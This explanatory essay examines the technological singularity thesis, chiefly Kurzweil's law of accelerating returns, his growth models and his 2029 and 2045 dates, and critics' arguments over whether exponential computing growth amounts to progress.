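# The technological singularity and whether exponential computing growth counts as progress

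## What does the singularity thesis claim?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which technology changes so fast that nobody living before it can foresee what life will be like afterwards. People who expect it mostly expect it within decades, and mostly expect computers to cause it. Machines would match and then surpass human intelligence, which would speed up most things because most things depend on intelligence. The best-known case for the thesis comes from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil and rests on the exponential growth of computing. Some critics doubt that this growth can last, and others doubt that a computer can think at all. The Australian economist John Quiggin took a less common approach in 2005, granting another twenty years of growth and asking what it would change.

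### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" came into the subject through a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann. In 1958, the year after von Neumann died, Ulam published a tribute to him that recalled their talk about how technology and ways of living kept changing faster. The trend seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity", a point past which human life could not continue in its familiar form. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, quotes this passage near the beginning, next to one by the British mathematician I. J. Good.

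In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good proposed a mechanism for an "intelligence explosion". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century. He declined to predict how its successors would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

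Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so close that the user becomes superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, whose steady improvement was his main reason for confidence.

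Vinge also noted that von Neumann seemed to mean only that ordinary progress would go faster. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and without it he foresaw "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He described how the singularity might fail to happen. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, hardware performance would level off, and people would own some very powerful machines that never reached superhuman intelligence. He wrote that this would probably seem a golden age and would also be an end of progress.

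Kurzweil turned the idea into a forecast with specific dates. His book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) proposed the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, improve exponentially because each stage supplies better tools for the next. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045, and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) kept both dates. In *Reinventing Humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) essentially equated the Singularity with the arrival of a world without illness, hunger or pollution, in which nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) makes almost any product on demand and people live as long as they choose.

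### Four meanings of one word

By the time of Sandberg's survey, the word "singularity" had nine meanings. Some are fairly unusual, such as the midpoint of a long S-shaped curve, where progress stops speeding up and starts to slow down. The argument over computing mainly involves four of the nine.

Kurzweil mainly uses "singularity" to mean accelerating change, a long process in which technology improves exponentially or faster and changes the economy and society with it. The process need not have any one day that stands out. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, used the word in much this way in July 2026, when he said that the Singularity was already here and that it was all one exponential curve without a decisive tipping point.

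Vinge's paper adds the claim that prediction fails beyond a certain point. The analogy is to a black hole, as Eden (2016) explains in *The Singularity Controversy*. Nobody outside a black hole can observe what happens past the event horizon, and similarly nobody with a merely human mind can work out what superhuman minds would do. This claim concerns what people can know and doesn't specify a rate of growth.

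Good's hypothesised intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which each improvement to machines makes them better at improving machines further. The economics writer Noah Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on such an event.

Mathematicians used the word first, and in mathematics one kind of singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Applied to technology, this would mean that progress reaches an infinite rate at a finite date. Sandberg also lists this meaning but says that few people, if any, find it plausible.

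One of these meanings can hold without another. Technology could accelerate for a century without any machine becoming able to redesign itself. Sandberg describes a model in which machines overtake humans without any acceleration. Their intelligence increases linearly, goes unnoticed while it is far below the human level, and then seems to jump as it crosses the narrow range between a dull person and a brilliant one. Some of the meanings also conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, objected in 2007 that Kurzweil extrapolates his trends past the point at which, according to Vinge, extrapolation stops working.

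Eden thinks there is less confusion than there seems to be, because every careful account combines acceleration, a break in history and superintelligence. That may well be a fair description of the literature, but it is less helpful for assessing evidence, because a chart of falling computer prices bears only on acceleration. Writers also keep proposing new definitions. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Are we just 18 months away from everything changing?*, defines the Singularity as economic growth so rapid that the intuitions of standard economics begin to fail.

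### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage every year, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. A bank account that earns 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows at 3 per cent doubles in about 23. Exponential growth can therefore be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" has come to mean "very fast".

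In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate itself rises as the quantity grows, so each doubling takes less time than the last. The quantity at date t is C/(T − t), where C is a constant and T is a fixed future date. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and the quantity approaches infinity.

Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then levels off as it nears a limit. Sandberg's example is knowledge in a universe with a finite number of useful facts, where each discovery leaves fewer to find. In his equation, the yearly gain is r(K − X)X, where X is what people know, K is everything there is to know, and r sets the speed of growth. While X is small, K − X hardly changes, so the gain is roughly proportional to X and growth is roughly exponential. As X nears K, the gain shrinks toward zero.

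Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth can look alike, as the table illustrates with invented numbers. Each quantity starts at 100 and reaches 200 in year 50. The exponential one doubles every 50 years, the hyperbolic one equals 10,000/(100 − t), where t is the year, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 400.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
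| 10 | 115 | 111 | 117 |
| 25 | 141 | 133 | 146 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 75 | 283 | 400 | 254 |
| 90 | 348 | 1,000 | 283 |
| 99 | 394 | 10,000 | 298 |
| 100 | 400 | infinite | 300 |
| 200 | 1,600 | no value | 386 |

A statistician with slightly noisy data would struggle to tell in year 25 which curve the data followed, but the difference would be obvious by year 90.

The hyperbolic column also shows how a quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date. Its first doubling takes 50 years, the next 25, the next 12½, and so on. These intervals add up to exactly 100 years, so infinitely many doublings occur before year 100. With exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time, so infinitely many would take infinitely many years.

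Exponential growth never produces a literal singularity, however high the growth rate, which is why the computer scientist Ed Felten titled his post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. Raising the rate from 60 per cent a year to 6,000 per cent brings the doublings much closer together, but they stay evenly spaced and the quantity is finite on every date. A literal singularity needs a doubling time that shrinks to zero. Felten notes that even faster-than-exponential growth may not be enough. If the growth rate itself rises exponentially, for instance, the curve becomes extremely steep but still has a finite value every year.

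Sandberg models knowledge X as growing at a rate gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ is 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If φ is even slightly above 1, the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives the hyperbolic curve in the table. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as knowledge accumulates.

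Felten's point does little damage to the thesis, because it refutes only a meaning that hardly anyone defends. In a discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out the steeper formulas because he thought infinite information unlikely. Sandberg adds that an infinity in a model is no reason to discard the model. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. A growth formula that reaches infinity in some future year may likewise fit the present well and indicate roughly when growth must start to follow a different pattern.

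Felten also wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in the comments, pointing out that human population growth had risen over the long run from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. He agreed that growth rates could not keep rising forever. But if economic growth could still reach 10 or 100 per cent a year, he thought most people would call that a singularity, even if growth never became infinite.

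### Moore's law and price-performance

Kurzweil's growth curves track computing, and two measures of it recur. Moore's law says that the number of transistors on a chip (the tiny switches that do the computing) doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, wrote in 1965 of a doubling every year, and the slower figure came afterwards. *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, a digest of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, reports that the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. This 33-millionfold increase amounts to 25 doublings in 50 years, so the rule has held up remarkably well. Felten uses a popular, looser version in which the speed and capacity of computers double every 18 months, or grow about 60 per cent a year. Over 50 years, his version gives 33 doublings and roughly a ten-billionfold gain. The six-month difference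 in doubling time changes the result by a factor of a few hundred, so the term "Moore's law" is ambiguous unless the doubling time is given.

Price-performance, Kurzweil's preferred measure, is the amount of computation that one dollar buys, corrected for inflation. Eden gives it as computations per second per fixed dollar. Price-performance need not follow Moore's law, which is about how many components fit on a chip. More components for the same money will normally improve it, but so will a better design or a cheaper factory. The measure applies to any machine that computes, including those built with vacuum tubes before transistors. This suits Kurzweil's argument, because he expects new kinds of hardware to continue the trend when silicon chips reach their limits, much as transistors took over from tubes.

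### A thousandfold gain, read two ways

If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about a thousandfold in twenty, because ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. Quiggin started from this figure in *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), a blog post he wrote after reading Kurzweil's book, and repeated the argument a week later in *Singularity draft review*. He found much of the book unconvincing and thought only its appeal to Moore's law was worth taking seriously. But he wrote that a thousandfold gain could mean two very different things.

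Exponential growth in computing could mean that computers in twenty years do mostly the same things as now, but much faster. A spreadsheet that used to recalculate in a second would take a thousandth of a second, and its user wouldn't notice the difference. As computing became almost free, its contribution to economic growth would shrink towards zero, and the rest of the economy would continue at its previous pace.

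Or it could mean that digital methods replace older ones in a growing share of what firms and households produce. By 2005 this had happened in communications, photography and music. Once a photograph is a file instead of a strip of film, cheaper computing makes photographs cheaper, and photography begins to improve at the computer industry's pace. If one activity after another becomes digital, a growing part of the economy expands at the speed of Moore's law. Quiggin doubted that this would produce exactly the Singularity that Kurzweil describes, though he thought a few years of it would make most current economic calculations irrelevant. In his analysis, which of the two outcomes follows depends on how strongly demand for computation responds when its price falls.

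Quiggin republished the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*, and again in November under the older post's title. The November version adds an introduction that describes the same two possibilities in terms of AI. If super-intelligent agents become a reality, AI grows so fast that it takes over the economy. Otherwise, it radically transforms some fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leaves others largely unchanged.

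## How does Kurzweil turn computing growth into centuries of progress?

Kurzweil treats Moore's law, the part of the book that Quiggin took seriously, as one example of a wider law that all technology speeds up. He argues that computing shows this most clearly, and that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. He supports this with a theory of evolution, a small mathematical model of computing, and an estimate of how fast overall progress is accelerating. The 20,000-year figure comes from the estimate, which does not follow from the theory or the model.

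### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) describes how one stage of evolution supplies tools for the next. DNA, for example, gave living things a way to record designs that worked, and evolution went faster afterwards. He thinks technology continues the same process. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) gives the example of computers. Engineers designed the first ones on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers had workstations that filled in many details of the next generation's design.

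Kurzweil says that what accumulates is "order", which he defines as information that fits a purpose. For a living species the purpose is survival, and for a program that evolves trading strategies it is making money. Doubling the length of a recording of radiation from space adds data but no order, and a better solution sometimes needs less information than a worse one. The definition is sensible, but it rules out measuring order by counting bits, and Kurzweil offers no other unit that works for every purpose. So nobody can check directly whether order grows exponentially.

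People can check what Kurzweil calls the "returns" of the process, such as a technology's speed or cost-effectiveness. He plotted the speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. He explains the rising growth rate by a second feedback loop, in which people spend more on computing as it becomes more cost-effective, and some of that money goes into improving it further.

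Kurzweil acknowledges that no single technology can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Each "paradigm", his word for a method such as shrinking transistors on a flat chip, follows a logistic curve, or S-curve. As the curve levels off, investment shifts to finding a successor, which then follows its own S-curve. He counts five paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators like those of the 1890 US census, relay machines, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. In the 1950s, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By then, companies were already selling portable radios with transistors. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

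A chain of S-curves produces exponential growth if each new paradigm multiplies performance by roughly the same factor and arrives after roughly the same interval. If each one added a fixed amount instead, the overall trend would be a straight line, and if the intervals grew longer, the trend would slow down. Kurzweil expects the exponential pattern to continue mainly because it has held through four changes of paradigm. This is real evidence, since relays and transistors rely on very different physics, but four changes are a small sample from which to predict that a fifth will come on time. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but doesn't expect computing to reach that limit this century.

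### The model and its assumptions

Kurzweil set out a model of computing growth in 2001 and revised it in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book. In it, V is the power of computing, in calculations per second per unit of cost, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. The equation V = c₁W makes computing power proportional to knowledge, and dW/dt = c₂V makes the yearly gain in knowledge proportional to computing power, where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The solution is W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start and t is time. Knowledge and computing power therefore both grow by a constant percentage each year.

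Kurzweil calls the first equation conservative because the gains from independent innovations multiply. If a better chip process and a better processor design each double speed, together they quadruple it. But W has no unit, so anyone can define it as whatever rises in step with V. The first equation is then true by definition, and the argument depends entirely on the second.

The second equation leaves out engineers, laboratories and factories. Faster computers help people design computers, but proportionality means that ten times the computing power must produce ten times as much new knowledge each year, however much people already know, which is a much stronger claim. It is equivalent to setting φ to exactly 1 in Sandberg's formula gX^φ. If φ were 0.5, ten times the computing power would produce only about three times as much new knowledge. If growth began at 10 per cent a year in both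 cases, knowledge after a century would be about 36 times its starting level with φ at 0.5, compared with 22,000 times in Kurzweil's version.

So far the model gives ordinary exponential growth, but Kurzweil's 49 machines seemed to show faster growth. He therefore adds N, spending on computing, and assumes that it also grows exponentially, so that N = c₃e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows at a rate proportional to spending multiplied by computing power, or dW/dt = c₂NV. Its percentage growth rate becomes c₁c₂N, which is proportional to spending. The solution is W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)], an exponential inside an exponential, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

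An example with invented numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose knowledge initially grows at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, and spending doubles every decade. The growth rate is then 20 per cent after ten years, 40 after twenty and 80 after thirty. Over the thirty years, knowledge increases about 24,000-fold, compared with 20-fold at a steady 10 per cent.

The extra growth comes entirely from an unexplained assumption about spending. Spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy forever. If it only kept pace, the growth rate would still rise, but far more slowly. The model also assumes that twice the money brings twice the discoveries, which ignores that extra teams may repeat one another's work.

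The 2001 essay starts from equivalent equations but solves them incorrectly. Its printed solution, multiplied out, has t² in the exponent, so the growth rate would rise linearly instead of exponentially. The 2005 appendix corrects this error and also derives double exponential growth in a second way, which requires no increase in spending. If a network's value to each user is proportional to the logarithm of its size, the growth equation gains a term W ln W, which is enough to produce double exponential growth. As in his discussion with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil rejected steeper formulas that reach infinity in finite time, such as dW/dt = W², and he added that the double exponential fitted his data.

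Kurzweil fitted a curve to the twentieth-century machines in which $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. The formula implies a doubling time of about four years in 1900, 14 months in 2000, 11 months in 2023 and 8 months in 2045. Because the curve has three adjustable numbers, it could fit the past closely even if feedback between knowledge and computing played no part in the growth.

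### Adding up 20,000 years

The 20,000-year claim is about technology in general. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil writes that the overall rate of technical progress, which he calls the "paradigm shift rate", doubles about every ten years. He measures progress in years at the pace of 2000. The year 2010 would bring two such years of progress, 2020 would bring four, and 2100 would bring just over a thousand.

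If the rate rises smoothly, the total for the century is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10/ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1), or about 14,800 years. A rougher method applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. The first decade then contributes 10 × 2 years, the second 10 × 4, and so on up to 10 × 1,024, for a total of 20,460 years. Both totals follow from the stated doubling, but Kurzweil does not show either calculation in the essay.

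His other figures give some idea of which method he used, but no single method reproduces them all. In 2001 he said that a century of progress would take 25 calendar years. The closing-rate method gives exactly that, with 20 years of progress in the first decade, 40 in the second, and 40 in the next five years, while the smooth integral gives 30 calendar years. In 2004 he put the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress. The closing-rate method gives 20, and the integral gives 14. But in *Reinventing Humanity* he wrote that the world would make 20 years of progress in the 14 years to 2014 and another 20 in the next seven. Here the integral is fairly close, at 12½ and 6½ years, while the closing-rate method gives ten and five.

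A slightly faster doubling would also produce the 20,000 years. Jim Fehlinger (2000), in *Re: Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, a message to an online discussion list, worked backwards from that figure and found a curve that doubles about every nine and a half years. The table compares the three.

| Year | Rate if it doubles each decade (2000 = 1) | Progress since 2000, smooth integral | Progress since 2000, closing rates | Progress since 2000, Fehlinger's curve |
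|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 15 |
| 2025 | 5.7 | 67 | 100 | 71 |
| 2050 | 32 | 447 | 620 | 504 |
| 2090 | 512 | 7,372 | 10,220 | 9,398 |
| 2100 | 1,024 | 14,759 | 20,460 | 19,420 |

About half of the century's progress falls in its last ten years, whichever column is used. Kurzweil also claims that the twenty-first century will see roughly a thousand times as much change as the twentieth. That ratio doesn't depend on the method either, because ten doublings multiply any starting amount by 1,024.

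Kurzweil's claim is easy to misstate. In *Escape velocity*, a summary of a talk by Kurzweil, Stewart Brand writes that the next hundred years will bring changes equivalent to "the last 20,000 years", which is a much weaker forecast than Kurzweil's. By Kurzweil's estimate, all the progress of the past 20,000 years would take only a few decades at the pace of 2000, and the world would match it well before the middle of this century.

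So the sum is roughly right if the pace of progress doubles every decade, but the model of computing gives no reason to think that it does. By Kurzweil's count in 2001, computing power doubled about every year and the overall rate of progress about every ten years, so computing power grew about a thousandfold in the time it took the rate of progress to double. He expects medicine and manufacturing to become information technologies too, which would tie them more closely to computing, but no equation in the essay or the appendix connects the two rates.

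### What is a year of progress?

Felten objected to the claim early, in *How Much Progress?*, a short post from about 2002 on the Princeton centre's blog. He admitted that 20,000 years had sounded plausible at first, but then worked out that it implies growth of about 7 per cent a year, or a doubling every decade. At that rate, humanity would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as between 1,000,000 BC and 1992. He thought this absurd on any reasonable definition of progress, which he took to mean something like the advancement of human knowledge, understanding or well-being.

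The arithmetic is right, because in any steady exponential each doubling period adds as much as everything before it. Kurzweil could reply that earlier doublings took longer, since he wrote that the rate is "currently" doubling every decade and that the acceleration has itself increased. If so, the distant past contributed more than Felten allows. But this doesn't help much with the recent past. Kurzweil valued the whole twentieth century at 20 to 25 years of progress, and a rate that doubled during the 1990s would give that decade at least seven of those years. Between a third and a half of the century's progress would have happened after 1990, and electrification, antibiotics and aviation would all belong to the remainder.

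Kurzweil's own figures for paradigm shifts also limit how long the doubling can have gone on. He says that a paradigm shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and only a few years by 2000. If that time had halved every decade throughout the twentieth century, a shift that took three years in 2000 would have taken three thousand in 1900. Going from a century or two down to three years takes five or six halvings, so the time can have halved every decade for at most the fifty or sixty years before 2000, and only if shifts had not sped up at all before that. Kurzweil also charts milestones going back to the origin of life, but the 20,000 years come from extending this short stretch to 2100, when a change on the scale of the World Wide Web would take about a day.

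Fehlinger tested the unit by choosing an earlier starting point. On his curve, the forty years from 1960 to 2000 contained 237 years of progress at the 1960 rate. In a novel written in 1956, Robert Heinlein imagined household robots by 1970. Fehlinger pictured Heinlein learning that the robots would still be missing after 44 calendar years, which held about 350 years of progress at the 1956 rate. He imagined Heinlein concluding that 350 years of progress was less impressive than it sounded. People's hopes may also grow exponentially, in which case progress would never feel as fast as the curve shows.

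The answer also depends heavily on which quantity one counts, even within computing. Kurzweil's 2024 book reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is 13½ doublings, compared with about 48 for the twentieth century on his fitted curve. By this count, computing made a little over a quarter of a twentieth century's progress in those years. But the increase in calculations per second that a dollar buys was more than 11,000 times the increase over all earlier history. Both counts use price-performance, and neither is close to the figure for years of progress.

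The economist Arnold Kling used a more ordinary unit, productivity growth. In an essay quoted in a reader's comment at Econlib (2005), Kling reasoned that if innovation doubles its pace every decade, productivity growth should too. Productivity growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the decade to 2005 would become 7 per cent in the decade to 2015 and 14 per cent in the decade to 2025. Another commenter, Barkley Rosser, replied that innovation can speed up without productivity growth doing the same. The number of patents had been accelerating for decades with only minor changes in productivity growth, as one would expect if each invention contributes less than the last. This is a good objection to Kling's inference, but it also weakens the claim of 20,000 years of progress, because a reader who hears of a century of progress presumably imagines being a century's worth better off, not merely having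 more patents.

Kurzweil made one forecast in these units whose deadline has passed. In an interview-style essay written at 53, around 2001, and reissued on the web page *celebrating: 15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near* (2020), he said that the next 25 years would bring four times the progress of the twentieth century. This was far too cautious if progress means calculations per dollar. In Felten's sense of progress, though, the years since 2001 would have to match four twentieth centuries, and it is hard to think of a broad measure of human life on which they have.

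### From the brain to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil bases his two famous dates on computing hardware, not on the years of progress. He estimates how many calculations per second a human brain performs, then reads off his curve when $1,000 will buy that many. In the 2001 essay, he multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶. In the 2005 appendix, he uses 10¹⁶, which he says is enough to reproduce what each brain region does. Simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10¹⁹.

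Both versions conclude that $1,000 will buy the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and that of the entire human race, 10²⁶ calculations per second, around 2049. Kurzweil says that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because on a steep enough curve even a thousandfold error shifts the date by only a few years. His formula supports this, since it reaches 10¹⁹, roughly a thousand times the brain estimate, around 2031. The 2001 essay also assumes that calculations from 2000 onwards run on circuits specialised for neural networks, which Kurzweil takes to be at least 100 times cheaper per calculation than ordinary processors. He estimates that this brings the dates forward by about six years.

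Kurzweil says plainly that hardware alone doesn't think. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Scanners would improve exponentially, researchers would turn the scans into working models of brain regions, and by the end of the 2020s a computer would have both the capacity and the methods of a human mind. His forecast for 2029 is that such a computer will pass the Turing test, meaning that judges who converse by text with it and with people cannot tell which is the machine. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, which reconstructs the book's reasoning, points out that the argument shows brain science growing fast "in some sense" but never translates that growth into years, so it gives no reason to expect the software by the time the hardware is ready.

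The same reconstruction shows why Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world spends about $10¹² a year on computing. The year's new machines then perform at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, about as many as all human brains together. Kurzweil thinks this doesn't yet expand human intelligence profoundly enough to be the Singularity. He places the Singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second and each year's new machines have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

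AI Impacts asks why a billion times should be the threshold. If machines that equal all of humanity don't transform life profoundly in the 2030s, the calculation doesn't explain why a billion times as many would do so in the 2040s. The billion makes more sense as an upper limit, a point by which something drastic must surely have happened. The calculation also counts only the computers built in one year instead of all those in use, though this probably changes little.

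Kurzweil's dates also conflict with his own formula. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s would take 30 doublings, or one about every five months. The formula gives slower growth and doesn't reach 10²⁶ for $1,000 until 2049.

### What Kurzweil has kept and changed

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps both dates. He has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on 2029, under rules for the Turing test that he considers much harder than the usual ones. As evidence that he is on schedule, he now cites large language models such as GPT-4, which learn from text, rather than the brain scans he cited in his earlier work. He also notes that the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus, which had hovered between the 2040s and 2050s, had moved to 2029 by May 2022.

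Kurzweil's law has become narrower. In 2001 it was the claim that progress accelerates in all of technology and in any true evolutionary process. The 2024 introduction limits it to information technologies, which get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This version is much easier to defend, but it is a claim about prices, and Quiggin had already granted that computing gets cheaper.

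Kurzweil's summary also no longer includes the double exponential. He now describes price-performance since 1939 as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, doubling about every sixteen months, whereas in 2001 he had it doubling every year and speeding up. Yet he also writes that the world entered the "sharply steepening part" of the exponential curve in the early 2020s. A steady exponential has no such part. It appears to bend upwards on a graph with linear axes, but the location of the bend depends on the scale of the axes, and a graph drawn in 1980 would have shown it around 1980.

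His more recent public statements add little. His website carries the 2001 essay with a date of January 2025 and the figure of 20,000 years unchanged. RIA Novosti's *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества* (2026) quotes him on 2029 and 2045, in words some of which come from the 2005 book. It also reports his complaint that economists expect technology to advance as 1, 2, 3, 4 rather than 1, 2, 4, 8. But an economist who projects growth of 2 per cent a year is already projecting exponential growth, so the disagreement is about the rate. In September 2026 the Hungarian site ma.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026) that he still stood by both dates.

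Kurzweil has somewhat changed what he expects in 2045. In 2005 he tied the date to machines with a billion times the capacity of all human brains. His 2024 book ties it to people who have connected their brains to computers and extended their minds "many millions-fold". At the new growth rate of one doubling every sixteen months, the 30 doublings he had expected after the early 2030s would take forty years, so machines would not reach the 2005 threshold until the early 2070s.

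## What does each side mean by progress?

Most of Kurzweil's critics accept that computing has become far cheaper. They disagree with him about what else has to improve before the world has made progress, and several measure progress in other ways. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, compares how much technology changed his grandmother's life with how much it has changed his own. Sharov and Gordon (2013), in *Life Before Earth*, estimate how fast the whole range of things a civilisation can do is growing. Leo Marx, a cultural historian at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked in his 1987 essay *Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?* whether better means serve better ends.

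| Yardstick | Who uses it | Would a thousandfold gain in computing raise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Order, or how well information fits a purpose | Kurzweil | Yes, if the purpose needs more computing |
| Living standards | Economists | Only as far as computing spreads through the economy |
| Knowledge, understanding and well-being | Felten | Knowledge probably, well-being perhaps |
| Change in lived experience | Nordmann | Less than electricity or antibiotics did |
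| Functional complexity of civilisation | Sharov and Gordon | Yes, while a shortage of computing holds other things back |
| Better ends | Marx | Not by itself |

### What each yardstick counts

Order, in Kurzweil's sense, is harder to increase than computing power. A random sequence has none, and neither does a regular one such as 010101, which carries no information after the first few digits. Complexity doesn't guarantee order either. A theory that unites several ideas is simpler than what it replaces, yet it may fit its purpose better. Order increases when the solution to a problem improves, but that leaves what Kurzweil calls "the issue of defining the problem".

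It is far from obvious what the problem is for a civilisation, and the choice matters a great deal. If a spreadsheet's purpose is to give its user an answer without a wait, the thousandfold speed-up Quiggin imagined hardly improves it. So even by Kurzweil's own definition, a thousandfold gain in computing can leave order almost unchanged. The exponential growth on his charts is in calculations per dollar, not in order.

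Leo Marx thought that whole societies had stopped asking what their technology was for. *Leo Marx on the Sources of our Technological Pessimism* (The Frailest Thing, 2011) quotes a passage in which he describes an older republican idea of progress, in which people directed better technical means towards social ends. During the nineteenth century this gave way to a belief in technology as "the basis and the measure" of progress. Marx found the later belief in a popular children's encyclopedia and in museum displays of early man, which presented the advance of civilisation as a series of inventions and so could not show whether a society had used them well.

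Marx's standard doesn't give a growth rate, and people who disagree about ends will also disagree about how much progress there has been. His complaint doesn't quite fit Kurzweil, who names ends such as the abolition of illness and hunger. But it does fit the price-performance charts, because they would look the same whether or not those ends were achieved.

Economists use a more practical measure, the value of what people produce and consume, so a gain counts for more when it affects something people spend a lot on. If computing took 5 per cent of a household's spending and became a thousand times cheaper, the household could buy the same things as before for about 95 per cent of the money. That saving is useful, but far smaller than a thousandfold improvement. The larger gains would come from new uses, some of which official statistics may miss.

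In *Singularity review repost*, Quiggin (2012) thought that people whose lives centred on computers had seen unusually fast change, while progress elsewhere had become very slow. His copy of Kurzweil's book took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring a book to his great-grandfather, yet anyone with an internet connection could download many books in minutes for a few cents. The average American spent more time in the car than a generation earlier, and a haircut or a restaurant meal took as long to provide as it had a century before.

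One of Quiggin's readers replied that technology had made printed books obsolete, so it no longer mattered how slowly they travelled. Quiggin reports that advocates of the Singularity make the same argument about transport in general, saying that slow cars are irrelevant if people can upload their minds and send them at the speed of light. The argument works well for books, since a download gives most readers what they wanted from a printed copy. For cars, it relies on a technology that doesn't exist, and it doesn't address services such as haircuts.

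People can agree on the price of a digital product and still disagree about whether it has improved life. A reader of Quiggin's 2005 post argued that digital cameras gave parents more pictures of their children, in a more useful form and for less money, and called this true economic progress. Another reader compared a $17 digital radio with a high-quality analogue set. The digital one was cheaper to make and earned a higher profit margin, but he thought digital products were often harder to use, impossible to repair and obsolete within two years.

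### A grandmother's inventions

Nordmann, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, rejects both the economists' measure of progress and Kurzweil's. He says that people who believe in acceleration rely on a chart of productivity that is nearly flat until about 1750 and then rises steeply. He attributes the rise to capitalism, and argues that new markets and a finer division of labour are not the same as technological progress. He therefore disagrees with Quiggin too, although both doubt that a singularity is near.

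Nordmann compares his grandmother's lifetime with his own. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, plastics, nuclear power, computers, most vaccines and all antibiotics. In 1924 she was one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Over her lifetime, child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent. Nordmann, who was in his early fifties when he wrote, could point mainly to computing and the contraceptive pill in his own life. He had watched men walk on the Moon, "with little to come of it".

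This is an effective objection to anyone who thinks that life obviously changes faster in every generation, but it is weak as a measurement, because Nordmann compares about eighty years with about fifty and chooses which inventions to list. One reader who at first agreed with him listed well over a hundred changes since 1957, including heart pacemakers, ultrasound, container shipping, satellite navigation and cheap air travel, and ended up persuaded of the opposite. Another reader joked about the timeline printed with the article, which showed a very large light bulb and a very small personal computer. Nobody has a rule for how much weight each invention should get. The fall in child mortality is much better evidence, because anyone can check it and it plainly matters.

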